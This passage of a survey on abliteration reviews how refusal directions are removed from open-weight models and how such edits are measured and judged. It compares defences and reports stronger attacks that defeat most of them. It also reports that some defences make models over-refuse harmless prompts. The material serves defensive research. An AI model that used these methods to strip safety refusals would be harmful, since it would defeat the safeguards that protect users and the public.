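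Each model made 5,400 decisions, covering 60 shares over 18 weeks with five repeats. Weekly price movements are close to random, so a consistent difference between two models reflects inclination more than skill.

The edited Gemma model bet on a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original (95% interval 8.5 to 16.0), and the edited Qwen model 7.4 points more often (5.0 to 9.7). Both versions saw the same evidence, and the gap also appeared in weeks when the market fell, so the market's overall rise during the period can't explain it. The edited models were no better than the originals at picking shares.

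The edited models also used fewer words of doubt when admitting a weakness. The rate fell from 3.7 to 2.7 per 100 words in Gemma and from 3.5 to 1.3 in Qwen. On a scale from 0 to 1, stated confidence rose by 0.109 in Qwen and barely changed in Gemma, where it fell by 0.008. Fafuła treats these opposite signs as evidence that the edited models are not simply less inhibited, but the fall in Gemma is too small to matter in practice.

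A change in refusal cannot explain the optimism. The unedited models never refused in any of their 10,800 decisions, so the edit had no refusals to remove and every comparison covers the same cases.

Removing the refusal direction can change a model's activations even on prompts it would never refuse. In the running example, ablation moves the average harmless activation from $(1, -1, 1)$ to $(1.12, -0.84, 1)$. If the direction also represents something like general caution, that shift could make a model more optimistic. Fafuła did not measure activations, so this is a guess.

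The data confirmed only one of the three preregistered predictions, the one about optimism. The results on wording and confidence came from exploratory analysis. The study had no control that removed a random direction, so any weight change of similar size might have had the same effect. Both edited models came from the same maker, and the experiment used a single task in Polish.

The files supplied with an edited model can also distort such a comparison. The edited Gemma model came with an outdated chat template that garbled the system prompt. Fafuła noticed this by comparing token counts, discarded the results and repeated all 5,400 decisions with the correct template.

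### The method or its implementation

Careless editing may cause these losses, in which case a well-chosen direction would avoid them. A June 2026 replication tested this on Qwen3.5-27B by comparing a popular public abliteration with a new edit that followed Arditi and colleagues' full selection procedure. The maker of the public version uses a direction from one fixed layer without checking alternatives. The table shows accuracy on two multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and the number of replies with refusal phrases.

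| Model | TruthfulQA, version 1 | TruthfulQA, version 2 | Refusals out of 39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 40.3% | 58.4% | 35 |
| Public edit | 34.5% | 51.3% | 7 |
| Carefully selected direction | 35.3% | 52.2% | 0 |

The experimenter had expected about three-quarters of the loss to come from the crude implementation. On the second version, careful selection recovered only 0.86 of the 7.02 points lost, or about 12%. It also removed more refusals, so the new edit did not simply trade one goal for the other. The 0.86-point recovery could easily be due to chance, because TruthfulQA has only 817 questions.

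This is good evidence that better selection of a single direction does not prevent the TruthfulQA loss in this model, but it doesn't show that every method must cause the same loss. Arditi and colleagues' procedure rejects directions that disturb replies to ordinary harmless prompts, which differ from TruthfulQA's questions about conspiracies and stereotypes. Including such questions in the search, or using one of the later edits that preserve activations on harmless prompts, might reduce the loss.

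Implementation matters much more for maths and programming. Depending on the tool used, Yi lost 18.8 points or showed no clear loss, although the edits may have differed in strength. In Young's 2026 comparison, some public edits removed more refusal than Young's own and still kept average ability within one point of the original model's. An edit can therefore remove most refusals with little loss of these abilities, although a bad edit can cause a large loss.

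The dispute is also relevant to the share decisions, because the maker of the public Qwen3.5-27B edit also produced both of Fafuła's edited models. The maker calls its published script a crude proof of concept, and the procedure used for the models is not fully public. Repeating the decisions with models edited along a carefully selected direction and along a random one would show whether the optimism comes from removing refusal or from the way this maker edits models.

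## How the experiments are set up and scored

Two teams can apply the same edit to the same model and report very different results if they use different prompts, generate replies with different settings or score them with different judges.

### Separate prompts for each step

An experimenter needs one set of prompts to compute an edit, another to choose among versions of it, and a third to test the chosen version. Arditi and colleagues kept the three sets separate. In the November 2026 comparison of older and newer models, Young used 400 harmful prompts to compute edits and 100 to choose among versions, then tested on 972 harmful and 350 harmless prompts.

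Testing an edit on the same prompts used to select it makes it look better than it is. Suppose 100 trial edits all leave a model refusing 20% of harmful prompts. On 100 prompts, the number of refusals varies by chance with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100 \cdot 0.2 \cdot 0.8} = 4$. If the trials vary independently, the lowest of the 100 counts is typically about 2.5 standard deviations below the average of 20. The best trial therefore seems to leave about 10 refusals, but it would leave about 20 on 100 new prompts.

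In Young's data, the method that did best on the selection prompts also did best on the test prompts in only 7 of 12 comparisons. The mismatches may be due to chance or to a difference in scoring, since the selection step counted refusal phrases and the final test used a classifier.

The same prompts can also end up in both the search and test sets because some benchmarks reuse prompts from others. Young compared the harmful test prompts with all 520 prompts in the collection the harmful search prompts came from, and found 36 exact matches and 8 close ones. Without these 44 prompts, two of the differences between older and newer models were no longer statistically significant. Developers may also have trained newer models on public benchmarks, in which case those models would refuse the test prompts more reliably than similar prompts they had not seen.

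### Four common benchmarks

Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) wrote roughly half of the harmful requests in *JailbreakBench* and took the rest from earlier collections. Each harmful request has a harmless counterpart on the same topic. The table shows how many prompts Young used from this benchmark and three others.

| Benchmark | Harmful | Harmless | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 100 | 100 | Comparing attacks and defences across ten categories of misuse |
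| HarmBench | 159 | – | Comparing automated attacks, with a classifier supplied for scoring |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | – | Checking whether a jailbreak produces a useful answer or only an empty one |
| XSTest | 200 | 250 | Finding models that refuse harmless prompts because they resemble dangerous ones |

The 159 prompts are the "standard" part of HarmBench's test set. That part leaves out requests about copyright and requests that need extra context.

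The number of prompts limits how small a difference an experiment can detect. If a model refuses a share $p$ of $n$ prompts, the 95% margin of error is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

At $p = 0.5$, the 95% margin of error is 9.8 percentage points for 100 prompts and 3.1 for 972. Testing two models on the same prompts makes the comparison more precise, because differences in difficulty between prompts affect both models.

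Some prompts in harmful sets are not clearly harmful. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) found that, without any attack, older models complied with a considerable share of JailbreakBench's requests and newer models complied with some. The paper suggests that current safety policies may no longer forbid some of these requests. Chao and colleagues also describe some of their harmless prompts as borderline.

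### Prompt format and decoding

Young used each model's own chat template and gave every model the same one-sentence system prompt. Gemma 2's template has no place for a system prompt, so Young put the sentence in the user's turn.

HarmBench's rules require each model's default system prompt. This is reasonable when a developer controls the service, but anyone with the weights can omit the prompt. Arditi and colleagues therefore reported results with and without it. Their further analysis suggests that the wording of Llama 2's prompt does not fully explain why the system prompt had a much larger effect on Llama 2 than on Qwen.

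Experimenters also choose how the software picks each token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. This makes results easier to reproduce, because a second run should give the same reply, but it shows only one of the many replies a user could get. Sampling draws tokens at random according to their probabilities. Arditi's, Chao's and Young's teams used greedy decoding, while Dubey and colleagues sampled.

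A limit on reply length can hide whether a reply that starts by agreeing to a request goes on to fulfil it. Chao and colleagues stopped replies after 150 tokens, while Arditi and colleagues and Young allowed 512. Even with 512 tokens, 65.8% of the non-refusing replies from Young's edited models reached the limit. Young also switched off the models' written reasoning, so the results may not apply to models that reason before they answer.

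### Baselines and controls

A refusal rate after an edit is hard to interpret without the rate before it. The ten models Young tested refused between 55.7% and 89.9% of the harmful prompts before any edit. After the difference-in-means edit, Mistral-Small-2409 refused 32.8% and OLMo-2-32B refused 33.5%, but the edit had lowered the refusal rate by 23 percentage points in the first model and 50 in the second.

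A random-direction control tests whether any edit of the same form would have had as much effect. For steering, the random vector should be as long as the real one. The size of the edit is harder to match for ablation, because it depends on how much of the activation lies along the removed direction. In a model of this size, a random direction typically accounts for less than 2% of an activation's length, and a refusal direction may account for far more. Removing a random direction may therefore leave the model intact only because it changes the activation so little. A stricter control would remove a direction that accounts for a similar amount of the activation but separates two kinds of harmless prompt.

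Harmless prompts show whether a model's low attack success rate comes from recognising harmful requests or from refusing too readily. Chao and colleagues found that Vicuna refused 9% of their harmless prompts and Llama 2 refused more than 60%. Some of Llama 2's resistance to attacks may therefore come from a general readiness to refuse. The researchers flag any model or defence that refuses more than 90% of these prompts, but say this quick check can't replace tests of ability.

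Repeating the search with another random seed shows how much of a result is due to chance. The seeds should also differ between models. Young used the same seed for all the larger models, so searches over the same settings began with the same 30 random trials. In two cases, two different models ended up with identical settings.

### Refusals, answers and nonsense

A reply that does not refuse may still contain nothing harmful. Suppose that of a model's 100 replies, 40 are refusals, 25 are full answers, 15 are partial answers, 10 are off topic and 10 are nonsense. The attack success rate is 60% if every non-refusal counts, 40% if any harmful content counts, and 25% if only full answers count. Reporting each outcome separately lets readers see which of these rates they are comparing.

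Young labelled a reply degenerate if it was empty, highly repetitive or largely unreadable. Young then used the classifier WildGuard to identify refusals among the remaining replies, and counted the rest as compliance. A compliant reply was labelled complete if it ended before the 512-token limit and incomplete otherwise, so a short answer that leaves out the essential steps still counts as complete.

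Of the larger edited models' replies that WildGuard did not label as refusals, HarmBench's classifier labelled 75.1% as harmful. By that classifier's standard, counting every non-refusal as a successful attack would have considerably overstated the success rate.

Nonsense is also hard to detect automatically. One of Young's rules flagged 162 replies for long runs of a repeated character. A recheck cleared 119 of them, mostly coherent code with long constants or ruled lines.

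Dubey and colleagues defined the classes differently. They counted partial answers as unsafe, and their degenerate class included replies in another language without harmful content. They observe that these replies are often unsafe once translated, so an English-only judge could misclassify them.

### How reliable the judges are

Judges range from lists of refusal phrases to safety classifiers and general-purpose language models that follow written criteria. Chao and colleagues compared six of them on 300 replies, 200 from jailbreak attempts and 100 harmless examples from XSTest. Three experts labelled the jailbreak replies and agreed about 95% of the time. Their majority vote served as the correct label. In the table, a false positive is a harmless reply that the judge called a successful jailbreak, and a false negative is a successful jailbreak that it missed.

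| Judge | Agreement with human labels | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| Llama Guard (classifier) | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% |
| HarmBench (classifier) | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% |
| Llama Guard 2 (classifier) | 87.7% | 13.2% | 10.9% |
| GPT-4 (language model) | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| Llama-3-70B (language model) | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% |

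These percentages imply that 110 of the 300 replies were harmful. A judge that labelled every reply harmless would have been right 63% of the time, which is more often than the phrase list was.

The judges' ranking depends on which replies they score. HarmBench's classifier came fourth here because it mislabelled many of the XSTest examples, but it agreed best with human labels in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*. *LatentBreak* (2025) reports that the classifier's scores barely changed across three random seeds, while a GPT-4 judge's scores varied more and included more false positives. Stable scores can still be wrong, since a judge may repeat the same mistake.

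Changing the judge can affect the measured attack success rate as much as changing the attack. In *MultiBreak* (2026), the rates from two judges differed by about 30% for DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-8B.

Human labels aren't perfect either. In *GuidedBench* (2025), two experts agreed with each other on 93.4% of 700 replies. The language model DeepSeek-V3 agreed with each expert more often, on 97.1% of replies for one and 94.9% for the other.

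A language model can also refuse to act as a judge. Chao and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B often refused, and that Llama-3-70B needed a specially written prompt. They bar anyone who submits an attack from using the benchmark's judge to develop it, because a search guided by a judge can produce attacks that exploit the judge's mistakes.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two judges that label nearly everything a refusal will agree most of the time even if neither reads the replies. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If two judges agree on a share $p_o$ of the replies and label shares $a$ and $b$ as refusals, then

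$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = ab + (1-a)(1-b).$$

Here $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each judge assigned its labels at random while keeping its overall label proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

In *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a GPT-4 judge agreed with the human majority on 96% of 100 replies. About half of the replies were harmful, so chance agreement was about 50%, which gives $\kappa = (0.96 - 0.50)/0.50 = 0.92$. The three human labellers were almost unanimous, so these replies were probably easier to judge than most.

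Young measured kappa before and after editing. On the unedited models' replies, refusal phrases and WildGuard agreed 91.7% of the time. The phrase list labelled 82.8% as refusals and WildGuard 80.2%, so

$$p_e = 0.828 \cdot 0.802 + 0.172 \cdot 0.198 \approx 0.698, \qquad \kappa \approx \frac{0.917 - 0.698}{0.302} \approx 0.73.$$

For the larger edited models, agreement fell to 71.8% and kappa to 0.40. WildGuard and a second model judge, Qwen3Guard, still agreed with a kappa of 0.82 on edited models.

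Kappa can be low even when raw agreement is high. On eight edited models that other people published, the phrase list and WildGuard agreed on 79% of replies, but kappa was only 0.18. WildGuard labelled 6.4% of these replies as refusals, so chance would have produced about 74% agreement. Readers therefore need the raw agreement and the share of each label as well as kappa.

Late disclaimers explain much of the disagreement between the phrase list and WildGuard. An edited model may answer a request and then add a warning that contains a refusal phrase. Over full replies, the phrase list counted 8.4 percentage points more refusals than WildGuard. When the list was applied to only the first 100 tokens, the average gap was 0.5 points, but the two counts still differed by an average of 7.0 points on individual models, with the phrase list higher on some and lower on others. A search that minimises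 phrase counts may therefore remove more refusal from one model than from another, even when both have the same count.

Young had no human labels, so the study can't show which judge was right. It cites an earlier benchmark, SORRY-Bench, in which agreement with human labels (kappa) was 0.37 for keyword matching, 0.61 for WildGuard and about 0.81 for language models fine-tuned as judges. Nobody had checked WildGuard against human labels on edited models.

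The kappa of 0.82 doesn't show that the judges are accurate either, because two judges can share the same errors. WildGuard and the OLMo models also come from the same developer, and the OLMo training data include about 50,000 prompts from WildGuard's dataset. However, the main OLMo result was similar with a different judge. After direction-based edits, the newer model's refusal rate was 36.9 percentage points higher than the older one's when WildGuard judged the responses, and 32.3 points higher when Qwen3Guard did.

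### Counting repeated attempts

The formula for repeated guesses at hidden knowledge also applies to repeated attacks. If each independent run has an 8% chance of getting a harmful answer, the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - 0.92^{20} \approx 0.81$$

over 20 runs. The unmodified Llama-3.1-8B also scored 8% in the random-noise study, but that figure is the share of prompts that gave at least one unsafe reply in 20 runs. A prompt with an 8% chance of success over 20 independent runs has a chance of only about 0.4% in each.

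The 81% also assumes that all prompts are equally vulnerable. If 8 prompts out of 100 always work and the other 92 never do, the average success rate per run is still 8%, but the share of prompts broken at least once stays at 8% after any number of runs. With an average success rate of 8% per run, 20 independent runs can be expected to break at most 81% of prompts.

Counting a prompt as broken if any run succeeds can reverse a comparison between a random method and a deterministic one. Suppose a fixed weight edit with greedy decoding breaks 40% of prompts, and a random method has an 8% chance of breaking each prompt on each run. After one run, the fixed edit has broken five times as many prompts. The random method overtakes it on the seventh run and reaches 81% by the twentieth, while the fixed edit stays at 40% because it produces the same replies every time.

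Both results are correct, but one describes a single attempt and the other a persistent attacker who can recognise a success. The comparison by Dubey and colleagues mixed the two, because only the noise method tried a new change on each run. Plotting success against the number of distinct attempts, or against computing time, would make such a comparison fairer.

A judge's errors add up in the same way. If it wrongly labels 1% of safe replies harmful, and its errors are independent, it will count at least one success in 20 runs for 18% of the prompts that never produced a harmful reply. Dubey and colleagues avoided this by reading every reply their judge labelled unsafe.

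### A minimal audit

Young proposes minimum requirements for testing how well a model's refusals withstand abliteration. The table gives a reason for each, mostly from the same study.

| Requirement | Reason |
|---|---|
| At least one direction-based method and one higher-rank optimised method | Gemma-4-31B refused 90.1% of prompts after difference-in-means and 0.6% after ARA |
| At least two random seeds per model and method | A second seed changed refusal rates by up to 25.2 points |
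| Test prompts from more than one source | After direction-based edits, the newer Gemma refused more than the older one only on the malicious-code prompts |
| At least two automatic judges | Each judge has its own errors, and one may share training data with the tested model |
| Results at more than one limit on KL divergence | On the selection prompts, changing the limit reversed the comparison between ARA and direction-based edits in three of four larger pairs |
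| A divergence measure over whole replies, and ability tests | First-token divergence missed large losses in programming |
| Human labels for a sample of replies | Automatic judges can disagree, or agree on the same mistake |

For the last requirement, Young suggests having people label 100 replies on which the judges disagree and 50 on which they agree. If the error rate among the 100 is near 10%, its margin of error is $1.96\sqrt{0.1 \cdot 0.9/100}$, or about 6 points. If people find no errors among the 50, the true error rate among replies on which the judges agree is probably below about 6%.

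Running extra seeds takes fairly little compute. In Young's study, a search on a larger model using one data-centre processor took a median of 18 minutes with a direction-based method and 81 minutes with ARA.

An attack that fails under these conditions shows only that a particular method did not work within a particular budget, not that the model is robust. On Gemma-4-31B, no difference-in-means trial with a KL divergence under 3, thirty times the study's limit, brought refusals below 98% on the selection prompts. ARA removed nearly all refusals while staying within about the original limit. Chao and colleagues saw the same pattern with prompt-based attacks on Llama 2, where three attacks succeeded 0%, 0% and 3% of the time and a fourth succeeded 90% of the time.

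The attack may also have been set up badly. The publisher of an ARA edit of Qwen3.8-27B reports no refusals on 100 selection prompts, but two of Young's runs with the same default settings left 59 and 63 refusals. Trying the attack first on a model known to be vulnerable helps to rule out a faulty set-up. If it works there but keeps failing on the target across seeds and budgets, the target probably resists that attack. Young's full protocol does not cover sampled replies, written reasoning or fine-tuning, so a model that withstands every edit in it could still be vulnerable to one of these.

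## Defences against internal interventions

Anyone who downloads a model can bypass filters that run outside it, so a developer has to build protection into the weights before publishing them. The developer can train or edit the model so that it still refuses after an attacker removes its refusal direction, so that this direction is hard to estimate, or so that harmful fine-tuning is less effective. The developer can also keep hazardous knowledge out of the model. Several defences stop the attack their designers tested, but stronger attacks get past most of them.

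### Training with the refusal direction removed

Refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT) teaches a model to refuse even when the refusal direction is missing from its activations. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, used 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals and 5,000 harmless ones paired with helpful answers. They remove the direction from a harmful request $x$ with probability $p$ and minimise

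$$\mathcal{L} = -p\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log P_{\text{abl}}(y \mid x)\big] - (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(y \mid x)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log P(y_u \mid x_u)\big].$$

Here $y$ is the refusal, $P_{\text{abl}}$ is the model's output with the direction removed, and $y_u$ is the helpful answer to a harmless request $x_u$. The direction shifts as the weights change, so the method recomputes it every four steps. This takes about 50% more forward passes than ordinary fine-tuning.

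The defence reduced the success rate of an ablation attack from 53.3% to 10.4% on Llama-3-8B, from 85.6% to 21.1% on Mistral-7B, and from 92.8% to 18.8% on Gemma-7B. On Llama-3-8B, the success rate of an attack that repeatedly rewrites the prompt also fell, from 29.9% to 11.5%. The team had found that four kinds of prompt attack push activations against the refusal direction, and that restoring the lost component made most of these attacks fail. The defence had little effect on ordinary use. Llama-3's conversation score fell from 7.24 to 6.98 out of 10, and the model still answered nearly all harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones.

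*Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeepRefusal, which computes the refusal direction once and removes it at random layers and token positions during training. The method selects each layer with probability $p$, and each token position within a selected layer with probability $p$, so any one activation loses the direction with probability $p^2$. Some training replies also begin with 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, and the model must then switch to a refusal. The table shows the effect of $p$ on Llama-3-8B.

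| $p$ | Activations ablated in training | Attack success under ablation | Borderline harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 77.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 79.7% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 73.5% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 3.3% | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 49% | 0.0% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 100% | 0.0% | 49.5% |

Protection appears suddenly between 9% and 25%, while over-refusal rises throughout. Over-refusal may rise because harmful and harmless prompts look more alike without the direction, so a model that learns to refuse harmful prompts also starts refusing some harmless ones.

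In the main experiment, with $p = 0.5$, attack success fell from 92.5% to 0.2% on Llama-3-8B and from 78.9% to zero on Gemma-7B, but only from 90.4% to 36.9% on Llama-2-7B. Llama-3-8B's maths accuracy fell by 3 percentage points, and its conversation score fell from 6.89 to 5.94.

Xie and colleagues also tried recomputing the direction during training, as ReFAT does, but ablation still succeeded 75.8% of the time. The two teams used different training data and slightly different attacks, so this doesn't contradict the 10.4% success rate under ReFAT, but it shows how much these defences depend on details of the training.

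### Making the direction harder to find

Removing a single direction may work so well because refusals are short and uniform. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) therefore fine-tuned models on longer refusals in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*. Each one contains a neutral overview of the topic, then the refusal, then the reason for it. The training set had 4,289 of these refusals and 5,711 ordinary replies. The table shows refusal rates on 550 harmful questions.

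| Model | Original | Original, abliterated | Extended refusals | Extended refusals, abliterated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 100.0% | 20.7% | 100.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 93.1% | 15.1% | 100.0% | 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 93.8% | 13.6% | 100.0% | 96.7% |

Abliteration lowered the refusal rate by 78 to 80 points in the original models and by 3 to 9 points in the retrained ones. Before abliteration, the retrained models scored at most 1.3 points lower than the originals on a knowledge test.

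The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the original models had no extra safety training. Fine-tuning on short refusals of the same 4,289 prompts might also have helped. The judge decided only whether each reply was safe, so it may have counted some incoherent replies as refusals. After abliteration, 10.9% of the retrained Llama-2's replies were incoherent, compared with none of the original's. The team tested only one kind of attack, on models of at most 7 billion parameters.

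A decoy defence leaves refusal as it is and corrupts the attacker's measurement. In *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026), Muhamed, Diab and Smith rewrite a few little-used neurons so that, on harmful prompts, they write a large vector at right angles to the refusal direction. In the running example, the true difference between the averages is $r = (3, 4, 0)$. If a decoy adds 20 to the third entry on harmful prompts, the attacker measures $(3, 4, 20)$, whose cosine with $r$ is only 0.24. Suppose a later layer then writes $(3, 4, 0)$ without any decoy. Removing the measured direction leaves a refusal component of

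$$5\,(1 - 0.24^2) \approx 4.7$$

out of 5.

But removing the difference between the averages still makes them equal at the layer where the attacker measured it, however large the decoy is. The protection must therefore come from places where the refusal signal and the decoy appear in different proportions. That may be why random decoys lowered attack success on Llama-3-8B only from 85.1% to 72.3%. Decoys optimised against simulated ablation lowered it to 1.8%. An optimisation run takes about two minutes, and the edit lowered knowledge accuracy from 68.1% to 66.8%.

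Muhamed and colleagues assume that the attacker has no copy of the unprotected model and does no fine-tuning. The first assumption fails for any model whose unprotected version is already public.

Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, go further and train the model to make harmful and harmless activations overlap along the refusal direction. With $h = \hat{r}^\top x$, they reduce

$$d = \frac{\big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}[h] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}[h]\big)^2}{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{harmful}}[h] + \mathrm{Var}_{\text{harmless}}[h]}.$$

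If the averages are 4.8 and $-0.2$ and both variances are 1, then $d = 12.5$. Halving every activation divides both the numerator and denominator of $d$ by four, so shrinking them all equally doesn't lower $d$. Other loss terms preserve the original model's refusals and ordinary answers, so refusal has to rely on some other difference between the prompts.

On Qwen2.5-7B, INSEP reduced the harm score under ablation from 0.80 to 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score for the most damaging of five attacks fell from 0.85 to 0.17. Knowledge accuracy did not change. However, most of the attackers' prompts came from the same collections as INSEP's training prompts, and the team did not test an attacker who optimises a new direction on the defended model.

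### The same defences under stronger attacks

In latent adversarial training (LAT), Sheshadri and colleagues search for perturbations to a model's activations and train the model to keep refusing under them. Representation rerouting is one of the unlearning methods that Che and colleagues compared. Circuit breakers apply it to harmful content in general, so the model often produces nonsense instead of a harmful answer.

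Muhamed and colleagues tested both on Llama-3-8B, along with ReFAT, decoys and RepBend, another method that reshapes activations through training. They attacked the models with standard ablation, an automated search that keeps the best of 200 weight edits, and an adaptive attack that re-estimates the direction after each removal. The table gives attack success rates, and its last column shows how many harmless but dangerous-looking prompts the model answered before any attack.

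| Defence | Standard ablation | Automated search | Adaptive attacker, worst case | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 88.7% | – | 94.8% |
| LAT | 6.8% | 82.3% | – | 20.8% |
| ReFAT | 4.4% | 85.3% | 60% | 60.4% |
| Circuit breakers | 1.1% | 24.0% | 75% | 95.6% |
| RepBend | 4.8% | 1.3% | 58% | 98.4% |
| Decoys | 1.8% | 18.0% | 65% | 91.6% |

Every defence in the table looks strong under standard ablation. But the automated search almost completely undid LAT and ReFAT, and the adaptive attacker succeeded at least 58% of the time against the four defences with a reported result. The adaptive-attack figure for the decoy defence is for a version with more varied decoys. The LAT model, which had a low attack success rate under standard ablation, also refused nearly four-fifths of the harmless prompts.

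Results for the same defence vary widely between teams. Against Llama-3-8B protected with LAT, ablation succeeded 6.8% of the time in this test, 45.0% in Yu and colleagues' test and 91.0% in Xie and colleagues' test. LAT's developers released more than one protected Llama-3 model, so the teams may have tested different ones.

The effectiveness of circuit breakers depends heavily on the model. Muhamed and colleagues found that circuit breakers lowered ablation's success rate to zero on Yi-1.5-9B but only from 66.5% to 65.0% on Gemma-2-9B. On Llama-3-8B, Xie and colleagues got past circuit breakers 1.2% of the time with a direction measured on the protected model and 48.0% of the time with one measured on the original model. An attacker who has both versions can use whichever direction works better.

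It is also unclear how much circuit breakers reduce a model's accuracy on ordinary tasks. Xie and colleagues report that they lowered Llama-3-8B's maths accuracy from 75.4% to 42.8%, but their table gives Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B exactly the same maths and knowledge scores with circuit breakers, which looks like a copying error. In the decoy study, circuit breakers lowered Llama-3-8B's knowledge accuracy by only half a point.

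### Resistance to fine-tuning

Tamper-resistant training, known as TAR, prepares a model for harmful fine-tuning by simulating it. At each step, the method applies a short fine-tuning attack $a$ to the current weights $\theta$, measures how harmful the resulting model is, and updates the original weights to reduce that harm:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_a\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}(a(\theta))\big] + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ordinary}}(\theta).$$

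The second term protects ordinary behaviour. Another method, SEAM, adjusts the weights so that each fine-tuning step towards harmful answers also makes the model's ordinary answers worse.

Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested the defences TAR and SEAM on Llama-3.1-8B. TAR lowered the success rate of a fine-tuning attack from 76.6% to 50.4%, and SEAM lowered it to 73.4%. TAR also sharply reduced the model's knowledge accuracy, from 68.0% to 47.4%, while SEAM reduced it to 63.0%.

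SEAM and TAR are designed to resist fine-tuning, which abliteration does not use. In one experiment, abliteration succeeded on 85% of harmful prompts for the unprotected model, 73% with SEAM and 26% with TAR. These figures count a prompt as broken if any of 96 edits worked. A single edit chosen in advance succeeded 58% of the time against SEAM and 6% against TAR. A second experiment on the same benchmark found success rates of 99% for the unprotected model, 98% with SEAM and 83% with TAR, so TAR's apparent resistance to abliteration is unreliable.

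Kuo and colleagues then added simulated abliteration to the training. On its own, this lowered abliteration's success rate from 99% to 65% of prompts but did nothing against fine-tuning. When it was combined with TAR, abliteration still worked on 67% of prompts and fine-tuning on 43%.

Defences against abliteration offer even less protection from fine-tuning. After 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning, Brugere and colleagues measured a harm score of 0.73 for an undefended Llama-3.2-1B and between 0.71 and 0.79 for seven defended versions. INSEP's score was 0.72, compared with 0.15 under the worst abliteration attack. Brugere and colleagues treat fine-tuning as a separate threat and left it out of their main evaluation, as did the papers on DeepRefusal and the decoy defence, but someone who downloads the model can use either attack. Arditi and colleagues fine-tuned the refusals out of Llama-3-8B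 in about ten minutes on one processor, although preparing the training examples took more work.

### Why protection against one edit may not extend to others

ReFAT and DeepRefusal train models to refuse without relying on the removed direction. Refusal must then depend on something else in the activations, which an attacker may find by repeating the measurement. Young cites a study of a 7-billion-parameter model in which adversarial safety training moved refusal to an earlier layer but left it in a small number of dimensions. An edit aimed at the old layer would fail on such a model, but an attacker could still succeed by searching again.

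Decoys and INSEP interfere with the estimate itself. Young points out that such defences may be less useful against methods that need no estimate, such as Arbitrary-Rank Ablation.

Fine-tuning is a more general attack than ablation, which removes only one dimension out of thousands. It can adjust every weight until harmful answers become likely, whatever mechanism produced the refusal. A defence would have to ensure that every such change either fails or damages the model. Kuo and colleagues argue that suppressing harmful answers cannot be enough while the knowledge behind them remains in the model.

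### Keeping hazardous knowledge out

Data filtering removes documents on subjects such as dangerous biology before pretraining, so the model never learns from them. Abliteration can then stop the model from refusing, but it cannot supply the missing facts. An attacker would have to obtain the material, then fine-tune the model on it or put it in the prompt.

Unlearning offers no such assurance, since attacks on the internals largely reversed the effects of most of the methods that Che and colleagues tested. But filtering the training data requires training a new model from scratch, and it may remove material that doctors or security researchers need. It also does little about harassment or fraud, which mostly require ordinary writing ability. None of the comparisons of defences above includes a filtered model, so they don't measure how long its protection would last under fine-tuning.

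Another approach leaves refusals removable but trains the model to give false answers to hazardous requests, according to Young's survey of defences. The model still has the hazardous knowledge, so methods for eliciting concealed facts might recover it.

### Releasing weights that nobody can recall

Brugere and colleagues note that a company hosting a model can add filters, watch for misuse, limit the number of requests and close accounts. It can also replace a weak version quickly. Once the weights are public, releasing a safer version does not remove the copies people have already downloaded. The developer has to choose a defence before release, while attackers can try many edits, keep the best one and use methods invented years later.

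Before publishing a model, a developer can remove its refusals, measure what it can then do, and base the decision to publish on the result. Che and colleagues compare this to structural engineering, where designers make buildings withstand several times the load they expect. The test estimates risk more realistically than a refusal rate does, but its accuracy depends on the attacks used.

Kuo and colleagues go further and conclude that robust safety for open weights will require eliminating harmful knowledge. The evidence best supports this where the danger comes from specialist facts. Eliminating knowledge helps less where the danger comes from general skill, because a model that can repair vulnerable code also knows a good deal about exploiting it.

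One argument for accepting the risk is that open weights let people adapt a model to their own needs, run it without sending private data to a company, and study its internals, as most of the research on refusal directions has done. Removing refusals also does not add to a model's skills, which is why it barely helped the small models in David and Gervais's security tests. If equally capable models are already public, one more release may add little danger. The last two arguments weaken as open models improve, because the same edit can unlock much more in a capable model than in a weak one.
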